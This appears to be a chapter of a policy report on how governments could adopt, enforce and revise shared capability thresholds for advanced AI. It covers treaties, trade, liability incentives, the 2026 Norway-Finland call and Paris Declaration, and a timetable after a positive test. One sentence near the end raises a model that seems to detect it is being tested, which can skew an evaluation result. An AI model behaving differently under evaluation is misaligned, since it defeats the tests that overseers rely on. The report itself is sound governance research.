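Even a good test has no effect until governments or companies promise to act on its results. They need a legal form for that promise, a reason to keep it, and a way to revise the threshold values as models improve. In autumn 2026, governments signed or proposed several agreements on advanced AI, but none contains a threshold.

### Five ways to adopt a threshold

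| Instrument | Who could block it | What enforces it | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Any country can stay out, and its legislature can refuse to ratify | International law and any penalties in the treaty | Years, or months if members can adjust the numbers by vote |
| Non-binding standard copied into national law | Each country can decline to copy it | National regulators and courts | Months for the standard, often years for the laws |
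| Standard backed by trade rules | Almost any WTO member, since the organization works by consensus | Trade disputes and retaliation | Years |
| Mutual recognition among regulators | Each regulator, for its own market | A regulator can stop accepting the other's results | Months, once it is running |
| Agreement among companies | Any leading developer that stays out | Reputation, contracts and sometimes consumer law | Days |

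Treaties are slow mainly because each country has to ratify every change. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, partly avoids this. Its members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote, and the change normally binds all of them six months after they receive formal notice. The two-thirds must include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. Adding a new chemical still requires ratification.

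An AI treaty could let members vote on tests and values in the same way, and require ratification only for a new kind of danger. It could also require separate majorities among the countries that are home to the leading developers and among the rest. If the first group consisted of the United States and China, each would have a veto. That is a serious drawback, but the ractopamine vote showed that a majority achieves little when the countries that matter most vote against it.

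The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, works without a treaty. Governments copy its recommendations into national law, experts from other countries evaluate the results, and the task force publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious gaps. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that being listed reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. The list works because banks and investors use it. An AI list would need similar users, perhaps insurers or cloud companies. National laws could also fall behind the AI standard, as they did with the GHS, unless they refer to the current version of the standard.

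Mutual recognition takes a long time to set up. In 1998, the United States and the European Community signed an agreement meant to let each rely on the other's inspections of drug factories. It did not cover all EU countries, even for human medicines, until 2019. Drug inspectors had decades of shared practice, which AI testers lack.

Companies can move much faster. At the end of September 2026, executives signed a "morally binding" accord to "self-police" after a White House meeting, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). But a company can leave or reinterpret such an accord as quickly as it joined. Competition authorities might also object if rivals agree among themselves to hold back products, which is one reason for governments to set the threshold.

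A non-binding standard that national laws refer to is probably the best form for a first threshold, because it needs no global ratification and a technical body can update it. A short treaty could later cover the promises that most need legal force, such as notifying other governments of a dangerous result.

### What could replace Codex's legal advantage

Under the SPS Agreement, a country that adopts a Codex limit gains a presumption that its rule is lawful. No AI standard offers this presumption. Another WTO agreement gives a similar one to technical regulations based on international standards, but it covers goods, and most people use AI models as an online service. The WTO's agreement on services gives international standards a much weaker role. WTO rules have also been harder to enforce since December 2019, when the Appellate Body could no longer hear cases because the United States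 had blocked new appointments. A country that loses before a panel can now leave the case unresolved by appealing.

Negotiators would therefore have to offer other benefits, and market access is the most powerful candidate. Members of the Montreal Protocol banned imports of controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined, so producers in those countries lost customers. For AI, members could admit only services whose developers apply the threshold, as V, W and X did in the earlier example. But a government might drop the ban if the excluded models were the best available, and the ban would do little to keep out downloadable models.

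Public procurement is easier to start with, because a government can set conditions for its own purchases without anyone else's agreement. The latest UK Budget, for example, allocated £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*. The government could limit its purchases of those defenses to developers that run the shared tests and act on the results. But public contracts make up a small part of the largest developers' business, and a defense ministry may want a model that the threshold restricts.

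Access to advanced chips would matter more to developers. American companies design most of the chips, Taiwan manufactures them, and Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the equipment, so countries without their own supply would have a strong reason to comply. The scheme would put little pressure on the United States, and China would probably see a threshold tied to chips as another form of the US export controls it has faced since 2022. The scheme would also give countries that comply the hardware that makes more dangerous models possible.

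Liability protection comes closest to what Codex offers. If a developer ran the shared test and took the required action, courts would presume it had taken reasonable care. Someone harmed by the model could still try to prove otherwise, and a developer that hid a result would lose the protection. Full immunity would be a mistake because it would leave developers no legal reason to do more than the minimum.

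These incentives could be combined. In the earlier example, acting at an uplift ratio of 2 would cost country Z $900 million a year, and access to the markets of V, W and X was worth only $500 million. If public contracts added $250 million and liability protection $200 million, the total would be $950 million and Z would sign. The figures are invented. The incentives would work only if V, W and X would actually withhold the benefits from a country that refused.

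Procurement and liability protection are the natural starting points because a single government can introduce them. Market access works as an incentive only if the group of countries is large enough that losing access to their markets would hurt developers.

### The September call and the Paris Declaration

On September 21, 2026, Norway and Finland launched an appeal that mentions capability thresholds (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They ask companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed."

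Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. Four days later, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 countries, still without the United States or China. Emarat Al Youm's *ترحيب أممي بمبادرة ضبط نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative.

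The call supplies only one of the four parts of a threshold rule, the action, which is a meeting of states. It doesn't specify which harms count, how to test for them or what result would trigger the meeting, and even the institution is only something to "explore." Still, a meeting of states resembles the duty to consult that all five countries in the earlier model would probably sign. The signatories also have some technical capacity, since half of the ten members of the international network for AI measurement signed at the launch, if the European Commission's signature counts for the EU.

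A second text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), followed on November 9 after a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. Its signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognized that laws should clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including cross-border harm, partly to give companies legal certainty, which could allow for liability protection.

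The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories of the declaration, among them the UK, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. CeSIA, the French safety group that helped organize the Global Call for AI Red Lines, said the declaration was too weak. The criticism is fair on thresholds, since the signatories set no shared limits on risk. But standard reports would make it easier to compare results between countries, and any later limit would depend on such comparisons.

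### Washington, Beijing, London and the UN

The United States and China have so far dealt with each other directly. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. They planned the next exchange for November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments. Neither government mentioned a threshold in its statement on the dialogue.

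The two governments used different names for the subject. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence," President Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese State Council's statement called it AI. The difference is harmless here, but to use an incident channel, the governments need to agree on what counts as an incident. If they do, they could later use the same channel to report dangerous test results before any harm has occurred.

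The UK will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both countries. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which EconoTimes describes as human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards against misuse. Burnham wants agreement at the November 2027 summit but told members of Parliament that governments might have to start applying safeguards sooner, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The AI Security Institute is due to publish technical proposals before the G20 meets in Miami, and the government has promised its full list of priorities afterwards (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

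The G20 makes decisions by consensus, so any member could remove a threshold from the compact. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that the UK can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the support of the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight schedule. The UK has also decided that international principles should come before its own AI bill, so it may ask other countries to adopt a standard that is not yet in British law.

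The UN says it has created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a separate dialogue among governments, which Guterres wants to be a stable place to coordinate AI governance. The panel could do part of JECFA's job for AI, but its mandate is to summarize research in an annual report rather than test models, so a faster technical body would need to work alongside it.

### Should a small group start first?

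A small group can agree sooner and learn from its mistakes before others join. The Financial Action Task Force began with 16 members in 1989, and more than 200 jurisdictions have since committed to its standards. There is interest in a similar approach for AI. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that countries other than the two AI superpowers increasingly see the need to cooperate. Norway plans to make the safety of advanced AI its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector, *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair*, 2026).

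A group could also prepare a text in case an emergency changes governments' minds. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. Without a prepared text, negotiators in a crisis would probably copy an existing standard, even a poor one.

The objection is that excluded countries would have no reason to accept numbers they did not help choose. A group without the United States and China would set limits mostly for models built outside it. China could object to a standard attacker designed in Oslo or London, as it did to the diet assumed for the ractopamine limits. Poorer countries might object too. Guterres has warned that the digital divide could become an "AI divide," according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

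Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different parts of an agreement. Laboratories in a small group can compare their tests and practice notifying one another without making decisions for other countries. Setting numerical thresholds is more of a problem, so the group could label them provisional and let each new member demand one review of every value when it joins. It could also invite American and Chinese experts to join the technical work from the start. The right to a review might tempt some countries to delay joining so they can bargain, but they would be bargaining over a working system, and the group's members would have some protection in the meantime.

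### Revising the threshold

Within about five months, models went from never completing the simulated network attack to completing it in most attempts. An annual review could have missed that whole change. Reviews every six months, on dates set in the agreement, would be safer. The threshold numbers would expire after two years only for countries that did not renew them, so one member could not end the system by refusing to agree.

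Each review would also check whether the test still distinguishes between models. Once a model completes the exercise in all ten attempts, testers cannot tell whether its true success rate is 90 or 99 percent. The test can still show that a model has crossed a low floor, but it cannot mark a higher band. Laboratories should have a harder test ready before then and run both on the same models. Suppose the floor is 40 percent on the old test, and models that score 30, 40 and 50 percent on it score 12, 20 and 28 percent on the new one. The equivalent floor on the new test is 20 percent, and governments that kept the figure of 40 would unintentionally loosen the rule.

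Some problems need a response before a review can take place. A test might leak, or users might find a cheap way to make existing models much more capable. The 1961 convention on narcotic drugs sets a useful precedent by letting a UN commission place a substance under provisional control before making a final decision. An AI agreement could let its technical body lower a trigger within two weeks if two laboratories in different countries supported the change. The lower trigger would lapse after 90 days unless governments confirmed it. The time limit matters because governments will be reluctant to give experts open-ended emergency powers.

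Loosening a shared threshold should be harder than tightening it. Six months under a threshold that is too strict would lose developers money and deprive users of a useful tool, but under one that is too loose, someone may release a dangerous model that nobody can recall. Tightening could require a two-thirds vote, and loosening a three-quarters vote and a 90-day wait, so that a government couldn't relax the rule for a model about to launch.

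A rule that can only get stricter would deter countries from joining, so the agreement should specify what evidence would justify loosening it. For example, laboratories might show that defenders have fixed the weaknesses a model exploited, or that an older downloadable model already gives attackers the same help. Changes to the comparison tools in an uplift test should follow the same voting rule, because they can loosen a threshold even when its number stays the same.

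### After a positive result

A result above the threshold should start a fixed timetable. The first two deadlines below are based on the incident reporting periods in California and New York, and the rest are suggestions.

| Time since the result | What happens |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | The laboratory tells the developer, its own government and the agreement's secretariat |
| 72 hours | The secretariat tells the other members which threshold the model crossed and under what conditions |
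| 14 days | A second laboratory repeats the test |
| 21 days | Members meet, and the developer's government explains what it plans to do |
| 30 days | The required action begins, unless the repeat test has overturned the result |

The laboratory should report directly to the secretariat, because a government might be tempted to delay bad news about one of its own companies. The first messages should stay private to avoid attracting attackers or moving markets. Other governments can prepare without the dangerous details. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026) recommends building diplomatic back-channels and networks of experts in advance, modeled on Cold War "red phones." It also points out that private companies hold most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures. The duty to report within 24 hours should therefore also apply to developers' own tests.

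During the 30 days, the developer should not release the model's weights. It could continue to offer access through its own service with extra safeguards, since it can still withdraw that access.

The developer and its government should have the right to contest the result, for example because the answers had leaked or the testers had made a mistake. Contesting it should not lift the freeze on the weights. Other members should be able to contest a negative result in the same way, particularly if the model seemed to detect that it was being tested.

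The chance that a restriction applies depends heavily on how members count the second test. In the earlier example, a model with a true uplift ratio of 2.5 had an 84 percent chance of exceeding a floor of 2 in one test. If both laboratories had to get a positive result, the chance of a restriction would fall to 71 percent (0.84 × 0.84). If members instead averaged the two results after a positive first test, it would be about 81 percent. A model that provides no uplift, with a true ratio of 1, would exceed the floor in about one in 44 single tests, but averaging would lead to a restriction only about once in 700 times. Averaging therefore protects developers from most false alarms without letting a negative second result automatically block a restriction.

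If a government still refuses to act after day 30, it should have to publish the result and its reasons, except for details that would help an attacker. Its developers would lose the liability protection and public contracts that came with the agreement, and the other members could restrict the model in their own markets. Those penalties would not stop a government determined to release the model, but its neighbors would have had a month to prepare.
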